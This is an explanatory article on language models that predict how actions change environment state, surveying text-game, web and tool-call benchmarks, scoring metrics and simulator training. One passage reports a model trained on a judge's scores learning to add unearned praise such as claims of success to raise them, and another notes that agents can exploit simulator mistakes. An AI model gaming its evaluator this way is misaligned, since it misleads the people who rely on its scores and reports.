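# Language models as predictors of how actions change environment state

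## What it means to predict the effect of an action

In research on language models, predicting the effect of an action means describing the situation that will result from it. For example, a model might receive a shop's records and a command to cancel an order, then predict which records will change and what message the shop's software will return. Researchers check the prediction against the reference outcome, which they get by running the command in the real system or in a program that stands in for it. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first quantitative analysis of this kind, using OpenAI's GPT-4 and a collection of small text games.

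Most of the interest comes from work on agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions (a tool call, a shell command) and software carries them out. An agent that can predict the outcome of a step can plan, meaning it can compare several steps before taking one. Developers also want to use a language model to simulate the environment while they train another model to act in it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) gives two reasons: the simulator needs no sandboxes or virtual machines, and it can cover professional settings where real execution is ruled out because the operations are irreversible or the software is proprietary. But the simulator may be wrong in ways an agent can exploit, and *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) warns that training then fits the agent to those mistakes.

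Predicting an action's effects also includes foreseeing harm. An action can look safe at the current step and still change the environment in a way that does damage later, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In an example from *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), a robot opens a window to let smoke out, and the wind blows loose papers into a spill. *SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail that predicts the risks of a computer-using agent's action before the agent carries it out.

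### State, observation and transition

The vocabulary comes from control theory and reinforcement learning, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets it out in plain form. The state is everything that is true of an environment at one moment. In a text game that means every object with all its properties. In the business system that Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, study, it means every record in every table of the database. An agent rarely gets to look at all of this. What it does get, usually the reply to its last action, is the observation. A transition is the change from one state to the next, and the transition function is the rule that fixes it. In symbols, with $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $o_{t+1}$ for the observation that follows:

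$$s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim \Omega(\cdot \mid s_{t+1})$$

The environment first moves to a new state according to $T$, then produces an observation from that state according to $\Omega$. The symbol $\sim$ means the outcome can be random; in a program without randomness, there is exactly one next state.

A world model approximates this process by taking the situation and an action and predicting the next state or the next observation. A language model that does so in writing is a world model in this sense, even if it was built for something else. The term also has looser uses. Zhu complains that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and even models that choose actions. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, reduces it to a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function, but also discusses a sense that concerns a network's internal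 representations. OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on the moves of Othello games, encodes the full board position in its activations, and researchers can decode it with over 99% accuracy. This is evidence about what a network represents, but it does not show whether a model can write out the next state correctly when asked.

According to Zhu, a system trained to continue text can predict the effects of actions because the text contains a vast number of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, so predicting the next word sometimes means predicting what an action led to.

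Test designers decide what the model receives and what it must produce. They can give it the current state, or only the history of earlier actions and replies, from which it has to reconstruct the state. They can ask for the entire next state, only the observation, or the state difference, which is the list of changes from the current state to the next. Only the state difference is practical for a database with thousands of tables.

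### Four kinds of effect

A single action can have several effects. In an invented example, a customer of an online shop has three open orders, including order 17 for a kettle, and the shop has eight kettles in stock. An agent sends the command "cancel order 17" and the tool replies "order cancelled". Three records change at once, and a refund follows a day later.

| Change | Does the action name it? | Does the reply show it? | When? |
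|---|---|---|---|
| Status of order 17: open → cancelled | yes | yes | at once |
| Kettles in stock: 8 → 9 | no | no | at once |
| Customer's open orders: 3 → 2 | no | no | at once |
| Refund to the customer | no | no | a day later |

The new order status is a direct effect, a change to something the action names. The changes to the stock count and the number of open orders are side effects, because the action names neither kettles nor the customer. Saban and colleagues include this distinction in their benchmark as "impact radius", whose highest level covers actions that change at least one thing they do not name.

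Both side effects are also unreported effects, since the reply doesn't show them. But not all unreported effects are side effects. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that deletes the file report.txt. The deletion is a direct effect, because the command asked for it, yet the terminal may print nothing. A simulator that fails to keep track of the deletion will later print the contents of a file that no longer exists. Side effects can also be reported, as the stock change would have been if the shop's tool had replied "order cancelled, 9 kettles in stock".

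The refund is a delayed effect because it happens after the reply. An agent that queried the whole database a second after cancelling would find the new stock count but no refund, because the refund would not have happened yet. Such delays are routine in real software. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Kubernetes, a system for running programs on clusters of machines, where a command returns long before the cluster reaches the requested state. In the paper's simulation, enlarging a cluster takes 55 seconds on average. In business the delay can be weeks. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) traces the problem of connecting such late results with the decisions behind them back to Marvin Minsky in 1961.

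Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between action-driven transitions, which the action directly causes, and environment-driven transitions, which the game's rules then produce.

### Scoring the cancelled order

Suppose a model predicts that cancelling an order will return the reply "order cancelled", change the order's status, raise stock from 8 to 9, and add an entry to the table of outgoing emails. The model is wrong about the email, which the shop never sends, and it misses the drop in open orders.

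Reply match compares the predicted reply with the real one. They agree, so the prediction is right.

Exact state match counts a prediction as correct only if every scored part of the state agrees with the reference outcome. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) computes it by applying the predicted changes to the old state and comparing the result with the real new state. In this example, the predicted state still has three open orders for the customer and has one row too many in the email table, so the prediction counts as wrong, as it would with only one of these errors.

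Intersection over union gives partial credit. Gupta and colleagues use it to compare the set of predicted changes, $\hat{C}$, with the set of real ones, $C$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\hat{C} \cap C|}{|\hat{C} \cup C|}$$

They average this score over all the steps they test. In the example, two changes appear in both sets, and four appear in at least one: the order status, the stock, the open orders and the email. The score is therefore 2/4, or 0.5. A change counts as shared only if the table, the column, the old value and the new value all match. If the model had predicted a new stock of 10, its wrong change and the correct one would have counted separately, leaving one shared change out of five and a score of 1/5.

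The reference outcome records the state just after the reply, before the refund exists, so a model isn't penalized for failing to predict the refund. Predicting it can even lower the score. If the prediction above had also listed the refund among the changes, the union would have grown to five and the score would have dropped to 0.4, even though the refund does happen the next day. To give credit for predicting it, a tester has to let time pass and compare the states again.

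### When another model does the marking

Exact comparison works badly for replies that contain a timestamp, a process number or a paragraph of prose, because no model could be expected to reproduce these character for character. The common solution is to have a second language model judge the prediction. In the Qwen Team's benchmark, the judge compares the predicted output with the real one and rates the prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. These ratings are averaged and rescaled to a score from 0 to 100. The judge is told to first sort the content by how closely it has to match. The printed contents of a file the agent wrote must match exactly, the version number of a preinstalled program need only be plausible, and a process number need only have the right form and range.

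The Qwen Team had three models judge the same predictions. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient and GPT-5.2 the strictest, but all three ranked the competing models almost identically (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99), so the rankings deserve more trust than the scores themselves. When the team used a judge's scores as the training signal, the model learned to raise them by adding praise to its predictions, such as a claim that the operation had succeeded "with all fields correctly populated". Saban and colleagues use a judge only for answers that fixed checks cannot settle. Even so, on 130 borderline answers their judge agreed with the provisional verdicts only 79.2% of the time.

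A judge can assess only the information it is given, so if it saw only the two replies to the cancelled order, it would find them identical and could not check the stock count.

Percentages from different tests therefore can't be compared. The same prediction about order 17 earns 100%, 0% or 50%, depending on how it is scored, and a judge's average of 60 does not mean that 60% of the predictions were right. Real results can differ just as widely. Liu and colleagues found that on tool calls that changed three to six entries, DeepSeek-V3.2 reproduced the reply in 76.5% of cases but the resulting state in only 8.5%. On calls that failed, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the state every time but the reply only 15% of the time, because it returned the error message without the structure that the tool wraps around it.

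Even two exact-match scores can measure different things. A benchmark full of actions that change nothing is easy, since every model that Liu and colleagues tested got the state right in at least 97% of such cases. An action that changes more of the state gives a model more chances to fail. One sample log from Gupta and colleagues lists 88 changes in four tables after a single operation.

### Three reasons for a wrong prediction

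A score also leaves open why a prediction failed, and the causes call for different remedies.

A model may mispredict the effect of an action because it was never shown the rule that determines it. For example, someone chose whether a shop's system sends an email after a cancellation, and a model can't work out that choice by reasoning about the cancelled order. Gupta and colleagues built their benchmark around this situation. Their system runs on 55 active workflows and more than 4,000 business rules that the agent cannot see, so a model must rely mostly on how such systems usually behave. A low score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the model's ability to reason.

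The model may instead have known the rule but not the current state. It is easy to guess that a cancelled kettle goes back into stock, but hard to guess that there were eight kettles unless the prompt or an earlier reply contained the number. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that a realistic state may be too large to fit faithfully into one prompt, in which case the part selected for the prompt can leave out facts the transition depends on.

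The remaining possibility is that the model had both but worked out the consequence wrongly. Liu and colleagues come closest to isolating this error because they give the model the complete stored state before the call and the tool's source code. DeepSeek-V3.2 still got the new state right in only 22% of the calls that changed one or two entries, and in 4% of those that changed seven to twelve. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the models answered with extended reasoning switched off and some outcomes depend on inputs, such as the current time, that the stored state may not contain. Such inputs may explain some of the errors, but probably not most of them.

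In a long history, the last two causes are hard to tell apart. Saban and colleagues describe a task whose answer depends on a number that earlier actions set or change 49 times and that the environment never prints. The true value is 89. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 arrived at 262 and then applied the rules to it correctly. At the final step, the model did not know the state. But the history contained everything needed to compute the number, so the model must have got one of the 49 changes wrong or lost track of it along the way, and the final answer alone does not show which.

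## Single steps in text games (ByteSized32-State-Prediction)

When Wang and colleagues presented their measurements at a computational linguistics conference in August 2024, researchers who wanted a language model to simulate an environment mostly had it write code for the simulation. Fewer had tried having the model produce the next state itself. AI Dungeon, a game whose world exists only in a model's output, worked this way, with inconsistent results. The 2024 test used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date. The test's design is less dated because it separates changes caused by an action from changes the environment makes by its own rules.

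### The games and the prompt

The data come from ByteSized32, a collection of 32 short text games that people wrote to illustrate scientific or everyday ideas. Depending on the game, the player might bring a bath to the right temperature, mix paint or take a photograph. Wang and colleagues modified the games to print their complete state at every step in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values. A state lists about ten objects on average. In a dish-washing game, the entry for a cup gives its type, whether it can be moved, whether it is dirty, what food is stuck to it (peanut butter) and what it contains. The agent is also listed as an object, and its contents are whatever it is carrying.

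The dataset contains 76,369 transitions from 31 games, collected by following each game's winning sequence of actions and trying every other valid action at each step. The remaining game supplied worked examples for the prompt. All the recorded states are therefore close to a successful playthrough, so the test provides little information about the messier situations that a confused agent gets into. The test uses 2,954 transitions, with up to ten that changed something and up to ten that changed nothing for each action verb.

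The model received the true current state, the action and a set of rules. Action rules give the conditions and results of each command. For example, to put an object into a container, the agent must be holding the object and the container must be open. Object rules describe objects' properties and how they change over time, such as how many degrees a stove adds per step. Scoring rules cover points, winning and losing. One or two worked examples followed.

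The prompt came in three versions. The first had rules that one of the games' authors wrote by reading the code and playing the games, the second had rules that GPT-4 wrote from the code, and the third kept the examples but had no rules. When the prompt includes the rules and the full state, most errors probably come from applying the rules incorrectly, although a prose summary of the rules can omit a detail in the code.

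### The sink and the cup

A cup stands in a sink, and the agent turns the sink on. The game first marks the sink as on. Then its own rules run, and water fills the cup. The first change is an action-driven transition and the second an environment-driven one. Wang and colleagues saved the state between the two so that they could test each separately:

$$s^{\text{act}}_{t+1} = F_{\text{act}}(c, s_t, a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = F_{\text{env}}(c, s^{\text{act}}_{t+1}), \qquad (r_{t+1}, d_{t+1}) = F_R(c, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

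Here $c$ is the context (the rules and examples), $r$ is the score and $d$ is whether the game has ended. For the environment part, the model starts from the true intermediate state, with the sink already on, and does not get the action. For game progress, it gets the true new state and predicts the score and whether the agent has won or lost. In the whole-step test, it gets the old state and the action, and predicts the new state and the game's progress in one answer.

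The cup fills as a side effect of turning on the sink. But some environment-driven transitions aren't caused by the action, because the games' clocks advance whatever the agent does. In one worked example, the agent tries to eat the dishwasher with a dirty plate. The attempt has no effect, but the state still changes because time has passed. So this part of the test also measures whether a model can predict changes that would happen regardless of the action.

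### GPT-4's results

The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy, averaged over the games, on transitions that changed the state. GPT-4 wrote out either the full new state or only the state difference.

| Rules in the prompt | Whole step, full | Whole step, difference | Action part, full | Action part, difference | Environment part, full | Environment part, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
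| Written by a person | 59.9 | 51.6 | 77.1 | 68.4 | 38.6 | 22.2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 44.1 | 49.7 |
| None | 54.1 | 52.2 | 70.8 | 67.7 | 24.4 | 22.3 |

GPT-4's best scores were 59.9% on whole steps, 77.1% on action-driven transitions and 49.7% on environment-driven ones. The whole-step score can be higher than the environment-driven score because they cover different transitions. For example, when the agent takes an apple and nothing else happens, the action changes the state but the environment does not, so the step is left out of the environment-driven score. The 49.7% is the best of six settings, four of which scored below 40%.

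GPT-3.5 did far worse, even with human-written rules and full states: it got 26.8% of whole steps right, 43.3% of action-driven transitions and 12.5% of environment-driven ones. The whole-step score more than doubled in one model generation, which is a good reason not to treat 59.9% as a limit of language models in general. That score was still too low for a simulator in 2024, since the paper estimates that fewer than 1% of ten-step runs would be right throughout.

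Transitions that changed nothing were easier to predict, but GPT-4's best whole-step score on them was still only 73.9%, in the difference format. The correct answer in that format is an empty list, so in roughly a quarter of these cases, apart from occasional formatting mistakes, GPT-4 reported a change that never happened.

### What the rules contributed

Removing the rules lowered accuracy on the action part only modestly, from 77.1% to 70.8% with full states. Accuracy on the environment part fell more, from 38.6% with human-written rules, or 44.1% with GPT-4's, to 24.4% with none. On game progress, GPT-4 scored 92.1% with its own rules, 81.8% with the human-written ones and 61.5% with none.

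A person can guess from general knowledge where a plate will be after someone puts it in a mug, but the game designer chooses how many degrees a stove adds per step and how many points a clean dish earns. GPT-4's general knowledge was therefore enough to predict about seven in ten of the changes that actions caused directly. Even when given the rules, it missed at least half of the environment-driven changes.

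Wang and colleagues found no obvious difference between human-written rules and GPT-4's. That holds for whole steps with full states, at 59.9% and 59.0%, but not for the environment part in the difference format. There, GPT-4's rules led to 49.7% and the human ones to 22.2%, no better than having no rules. They don't explain the gap. Perhaps GPT-4's version, which it wrote object by object from the code, described the passage of time more completely.

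### Full states or differences

A state difference should be easier to write because it is shorter. In this test, the difference included the full entry for each changed object. If the agent puts a plate into a mug, the correct difference contains the complete new entries for the agent and the mug, including unchanged properties, and a separate list of removed objects, which is empty here.

With human-written rules, the difference format raised GPT-4's whole-step accuracy on unchanged cases from 63.5% to 73.9% but lowered it on changed cases from 59.9% to 51.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the format is more complicated to produce, and that GPT-4 made too few formatting mistakes with full states to gain much from a shorter answer. With rules that GPT-4 wrote itself, the format did not lower accuracy on changed cases.

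On the environment part with human-written rules, switching to differences raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on unchanged cases from 22.0% to 74.2% but cut its accuracy on changed cases from 12.5% to 0.4%. A model that usually returned an empty list, whatever the situation, would score about the same. High accuracy on unchanged cases is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict effects, at least in this format.

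The choice also depends on the environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text world models, finds that full states are well suited to compact settings such as text games, and differences to large ones such as web pages.

### Temperatures, timers and cameras

Wang and colleagues sorted GPT-4's errors by the property that should have changed, using the setting with human-written rules and full states. GPT-4 handled most simple yes-or-no properties well. The errors clustered in three groups:

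- values that need arithmetic, such as an object's temperature or the number of steps a food has spent above its safe storage temperature
- values that they class as common sense, among them a camera's aperture and the object it is focused on
- values that need some science, such as whether a light bulb is on

They also distinguished between GPT-4 changing the property to a wrong value and leaving it at its old one. The second error became more common when GPT-4 had to predict the whole step at once. It then concentrated on the action's effects and left unchanged some properties that it updated correctly when it predicted only the environment's effects. In the sink example, it would predict that the tap turns on but the cup stays empty.

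If part of the difficulty is that one answer has to cover both kinds of change, a model used as a simulator might do better when asked to predict them one after the other. The 2024 experiments don't settle this, because the environment test started from the true intermediate state. In practice, the second prediction would start from the first, including any errors in it.

### Four of the authors against GPT-4

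In a small comparison that Wang and colleagues call preliminary, people scored 80% and GPT-4 scored about 50%. Neither score estimates general ability, because they chose the five games on which GPT-4 had been worst at action-driven transitions. From each game they drew 20 transitions, aiming for ten that GPT-4 had got right and ten that it had got wrong, so the sampling fixed GPT-4's score at about 50% in advance.

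The annotators were four of the paper's authors. Six of the seven authors had also published the original game collection, so at least three of the four probably knew the games well. The annotators had the human-written rules and wrote out full states, as GPT-4 had to. Human scores on the other 26 games are unknown.

It is also unclear which function the annotators modelled. According to the paper's text, it was the action-driven function, but according to the caption of the results table, it was the complete one. The difference matters because the complete function includes the environment-driven changes, which GPT-4 predicted least accurately. The natural comparison for the human score is the 77.1% column if the text is correct and the 59.9% column if the caption is, though the selection of games complicates either comparison.

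The table's printed averages, 0.80 for the annotators and 0.49 for GPT-4, seem to leave out the photography game or give it almost no weight. The annotators scored 0.83 on that game and GPT-4 scored 0.00. The plain mean of all five games is 0.81 for the annotators and 0.39 for GPT-4, but the printed averages match the mean of the other four.

If about half of the transitions people were given were ones GPT-4 had got wrong, and people got 80% of the total right, then they solved at least about 60% of GPT-4's failures, even assuming they made no mistakes on the other half. Most of the transitions GPT-4 got wrong were therefore solvable from the rules and the state, at least by people who knew the games. But the annotators got only 50% right on the clean-energy game, which suggests that writing out a complete state without a mistake is harder than it sounds.

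### Training a small model on the task

GPT-4 was not trained specifically for this task. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how such training affected a much smaller model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They used the same 2,954 test cases, with the human-written rules and the difference format.

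Ordinary training teaches a model to reproduce a reference text token by token, which is not quite the same as getting the predicted state right. Wu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program compares each with the reference outcome, and training makes the better answers more likely. With five answers per question, answer $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the weight

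$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_5)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_5)}$$

If one answer is right and four are wrong, the right one gets a positive weight and the others get negative weights. If all five are wrong and earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. This would usually have happened with the untrained model, which got 0.08% of the changed cases right. Wu and colleagues therefore began with supervised training on 4,237 correct answers collected from R1.

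They tried two rewards. The binary one gives 1 for a completely correct answer and 0 for anything else. The other adds partial credit:

$$R = 0.1 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{all}} + 1 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{changed}} + 0.2 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]$$

The first term is the share of all properties that the model got right, the second is the share among properties that should have changed, and the third is the binary reward.

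| Model | Unchanged cases | Changed cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained for the task | 11.98% | 0.08% | 7.11% |
| After supervised training | 38.88% | 24.21% | 32.87% |
| After reinforcement learning, binary reward | 73.57% | 33.14% | 57.01% |
| After reinforcement learning, partial credit | 83.66% | 33.80% | 63.24% |
| GPT-4, from Wang and colleagues | 73.90% | 51.60% | 64.76% |

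With the binary reward, reinforcement learning added 34.7 points on unchanged cases and 8.9 on changed ones. Much of the gain on unchanged cases probably came from the model learning to answer "nothing changes". All 4,237 supervised examples involved a change, so the model first saw cases with that answer during reinforcement learning.

How often a model predicts no change depends partly on the training mix. More than 85% of the available training cases are unchanged, and Wu and colleagues discarded most of them, keeping 40 for every 100 changed cases with the binary reward and 5 for every 100 with partial credit. When they kept more, accuracy rose on unchanged cases and fell on changed ones. Partial credit raised accuracy on changed cases only from 33.14% to 33.80%, a difference of about eight test cases.

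Wu and colleagues conclude that their small model rivals GPT-4 overall, though they note that it falls short on changed cases. The overall score is a poor basis for this comparison because, judging from the scores, about 59% of the test cases are unchanged. A program that always answered "nothing changes" would therefore score 59%, which is higher than the small model scored with the binary reward and only about six points below GPT-4. The comparison also uses GPT-4's results from the difference format with human-written rules, where it leads the small model by 18 points on changed cases. GPT-4's best score on those cases, 59.9%, is 26 points ahead.

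The small model had an advantage of its own, since its training and test transitions come from the same pool of 31 games. The result shows that a model with 1.5 billion parameters can learn a fair amount about these games. Wu and colleagues leave testing such a model on unfamiliar games to later work.

These 2025 scores appear to be the latest published on this data. Two newer papers, *ByteSized32Refactored* (2025) and *Agent2World* (2025), also use the ByteSized32 games, but they test whether a model can write a working game as code, so their scores are not comparable with these. Results on other text games are higher. *HyperWorld* (2026) reports 71% to 73% exact match for small trained models, and *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports a perfect score for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a version of reversi. However, the games and the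 mix of cases differ too much for a direct comparison.

### The same training on web pages

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded visits to sites in WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The state is a page's accessibility tree, a text outline of its elements. After an action such as a click, the model has to list every element that was added, removed or updated. An entry counts as correct only if it matches the real one in every field, including the element's number and the exact wording of a product name.

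The score, which also served as the reward, is the F1 score. It combines precision $P$, the share of predicted changes that are real, with recall $R$, the share of real changes that the model predicted:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The invented prediction for the cancelled kettle order contained three changes, two of them real, and missed one of the three real changes. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 2/3, whereas intersection over union gave 0.5. F1 is higher than intersection over union whenever a prediction is partly right.

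On this measure, the small model went from 11.83% before training to 49.94% after supervised training and 65.11% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also raised precision from 48.99% to 72.77%, so the model listed far fewer changes that did not occur. The size of the gain is uncertain. Wu and colleagues dropped about half of the recorded cases because they were too long, so the scores apply to shorter pages. They tested on 1% of the remaining 7,000 cases, or about 70, and chose the version of the model for their agent experiments by its reward on those same cases, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

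They then gave the predictions to a web agent. DeepSeek-V3 proposed actions, and the small model predicted how each of the three most frequent proposals would change the page. DeepSeek-V3 summarised those changes and rated them against the goal from 1 to 5, and the agent took the action with the highest average rating. It completed 12.06% of the WebArena tasks with the supervised predictor and 14.29% with the one trained by reinforcement learning. Success rose from 6.63% to 10.71% on the code-hosting site but fell from 11.54% to 10.99% on the content-management site. Wu and colleagues did not run the agent without a predictor, so these figures only compare a better predictor with a worse one. The agent might have done as well or better by acting on its first choice.

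## Many steps in a row in text environments (From Word to World)

Every prediction in the 2024 test started from the true state. A simulator starts from the true state only at its first step, because it builds each later prediction on its earlier ones. If it leaves out the cup in the sink at step 2, the cup is still missing at step 9.

The simplest estimate of the damage assumes that each step is right with probability $p$, that errors are independent of one another and that nothing repairs them. A run of $n$ steps is then right throughout with probability

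$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p^n$$

Wang and colleagues estimated the result for ten-step runs by applying this formula to GPT-4's 59.9%, which gives $0.599^{10}$, or about 0.6%. They did not run ten-step simulations.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. They ask how long a run can get before the chance of a flawless one falls to some level $s$:

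$$H_s = \left\lceil \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \right\rceil$$

For $s = 0.5$, the formula gives these lengths:

| Single-step accuracy | Steps until a flawless run is no better than a coin toss |
|---|---|
| 59.9% | 2 |
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to the score but makes the average run of correct steps ten times as long. Two simulators with similar single-step accuracy can therefore differ greatly over many steps.

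### When the formula misleads

Suppose a simulated shop should have 9 kettles after a cancellation, and the model predicts 10. If the remaining steps only concern toasters, the mistake has no consequences. If the agent checks the real stock page, it gets the correct number and the mistake doesn't carry over to later steps. In both cases the formula overestimates the effect of the mistake.

In a closed simulation, however, the model also predicts the stock page. Its predicted replies replace real ones in the history it reads at the next step, as Long and colleagues describe, so the simulated shop may go on to sell a tenth kettle. Liu and colleagues call a related failure "state drift", in which a model without persistent memory silently loses earlier changes.

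A mistake can also make further mistakes more likely, even unrelated ones, and then the formula is too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a simple task. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

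To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. A turn counted as right if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so the drop was not simply old errors carried forward. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean history but still got worse with a flawed one.

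Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning never referred back to those answers, which may be why. In the adding task, a model can work out the total again from the words and the dictionary. But a simulator may not be able to ignore its earlier replies, because they are often the only record of what it has made up, such as the products on a page.

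### Five environments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, tested whole runs as well as single steps. They presented the work at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, and the preprint, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), gives the detailed results. They used five environments:

- ALFWorld, a household game with tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine
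- SciWorld, a game of school-science tasks, such as measuring the melting point of tin
- TextWorld, a generator of adventure games with rooms, keys and locked doors
- WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent has to find and buy an item that fits a request
- StableToolBench, a collection of single calls to online services

The simulator reads the earlier actions and replies, then predicts the next reply and whether the task has just succeeded. Li and colleagues call the reply a state, though it is only an observation. For ALFWorld and SciWorld, they also gave the simulator the hidden part of the initial state. An ALFWorld prompt, for example, lists the contents of each closed cabinet. They did not provide the hidden state for the other three environments.

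From Word to World compares models that received only a prompt with two small models fine-tuned as simulators, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training data came from GPT-4o acting in the real environments, with 40,000 runs for each game and 70,000 for the shop, including failed runs. StableToolBench supplied 160,000 single calls. The table shows how often, in percent, the predicted reply and success flag exactly matched the real ones.

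| Simulator | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.09 | 13.06 | 9.20 | 46.12 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.13 | 49.44 | 44.27 | 65.90 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.73 | 56.83 | 17.70 | 58.80 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.04 | 73.08 | 49.12 | 56.65 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.87 | 98.60 | 70.60 | 79.05 | 48.90 |

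With three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SciWorld rose from 56.83% to 73.08%, and GPT-5's rose from 13.06% to 49.44%. The models probably learned how the game phrases its replies, since three examples can't teach much about heat or electricity. For example, when a command makes no sense, SciWorld returns "No known action matches that input", while ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens". If so, the scores without examples understate how well the models can predict the effects of actions.

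Examples helped less on WebShop. The paper's text reports scores in the mid-50s with examples, but its table lists 56.65% to 66.09% for the seven prompted models. An example from another shopping trip doesn't show the model what the shop stocks. This problem is worse on StableToolBench. In one printed case, the simulated service answered a request for Japanese bank codes with four banks and codes such as 01234567. No prompted model matched a single reply exactly. The fine-tuned models matched about 49% of replies, and their word-level F1 score was 79%, compared with at most 14% for the prompted models.

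### Replaying a simulated run

To test whole runs, Li and colleagues let an agent act inside the fine-tuned simulator until the task ended. They then took the agent's actions and carried them out in the real environment, in the same order, without letting the agent react to the real replies. Their consistency ratio compares the result with how the same agent does when it works in the real environment from the start:

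$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{success rate of the replayed actions}}{\text{success rate of the agent in the real environment}}$$

For instance, GPT-4o succeeded in 29.36% of real WebShop tasks. The actions it chose inside the Qwen simulator succeeded in 16.51% of tasks when replayed, so its ratio is 0.56. The table gives averages over seven agents, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The success rates, in percent, are for the Qwen simulator. The table omits StableToolBench because its tasks have only one step.

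| Environment | Real environment | Inside the simulator | Replayed | CR, Qwen | CR, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.51 | 58.16 | 59.19 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| SciWorld | 45.43 | 42.10 | 41.13 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| TextWorld | 99.47 | 99.92 | 91.58 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| WebShop | 30.17 | 21.79 | 20.13 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

In TextWorld, single-step accuracy was 70.6%, so the formula gives only about 3% of ten-step runs as right throughout, yet 91.58% of the replayed runs succeeded. Much of the difference comes from wording. When an agent examined a door in one game, the real reply began "it is what it is, a wooden door", and the simulator wrote that the door "looks well-built". Exact match counts this mismatch as an error, although the mismatch does not affect the rest of the game.

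TextWorld is also an easy test of a simulator. In the game printed in the paper, the instructions give the whole route, from getting the key in the trunk to putting the milk on the stove. An agent that follows such instructions will usually succeed on replay, almost regardless of the simulator's output. The ratios for ALFWorld and SciWorld are better evidence because the agent has to find things out in those environments.

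The ratio compares only success rates, so it can also be high despite considerable error. The real and replayed runs may succeed on different tasks, and a simulator may describe a room wrongly without affecting the outcome. Some ratios exceed 1. On SciWorld, GPT-4.1 had a success rate of 46.32% when the actions it chose in the simulator were replayed in the real game, slightly higher than the 43.41% it achieved by playing the real game directly. With 200 test games, the difference is about six tasks and could easily be due to chance.

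The ratio also doesn't show whether the simulator labelled success correctly. GPT-4o-mini completed every TextWorld game inside the Qwen simulator, but only 69.36% of those runs succeeded on replay, so the simulator wrongly labelled almost a third of them as successes. On SciWorld, it underestimated the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which succeeded in 45.64% of simulated runs and 57.95% of replayed ones. Training an agent on the simulator's labels would therefore reward some failed runs and penalise others that should have counted as successes.

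### What the simulated shop lacked

Consistency fell sharply only in WebShop, mostly because the agents did worse inside the simulation. They bought a suitable item in 21.79% of simulated runs, compared with 30.17% of real ones. Replaying the actions from the simulated runs in the real environment lowered the rate by less than two more percentage points.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the search results, which the simulator could not reproduce accurately. When they started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. They report this result for only one agent, but the size of the increase suggests that the simulator had learned enough about how the shop's pages respond to clicks and mainly lacked facts about the shop's stock. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator had equivalent facts from the start, which probably explains part of its success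 there.

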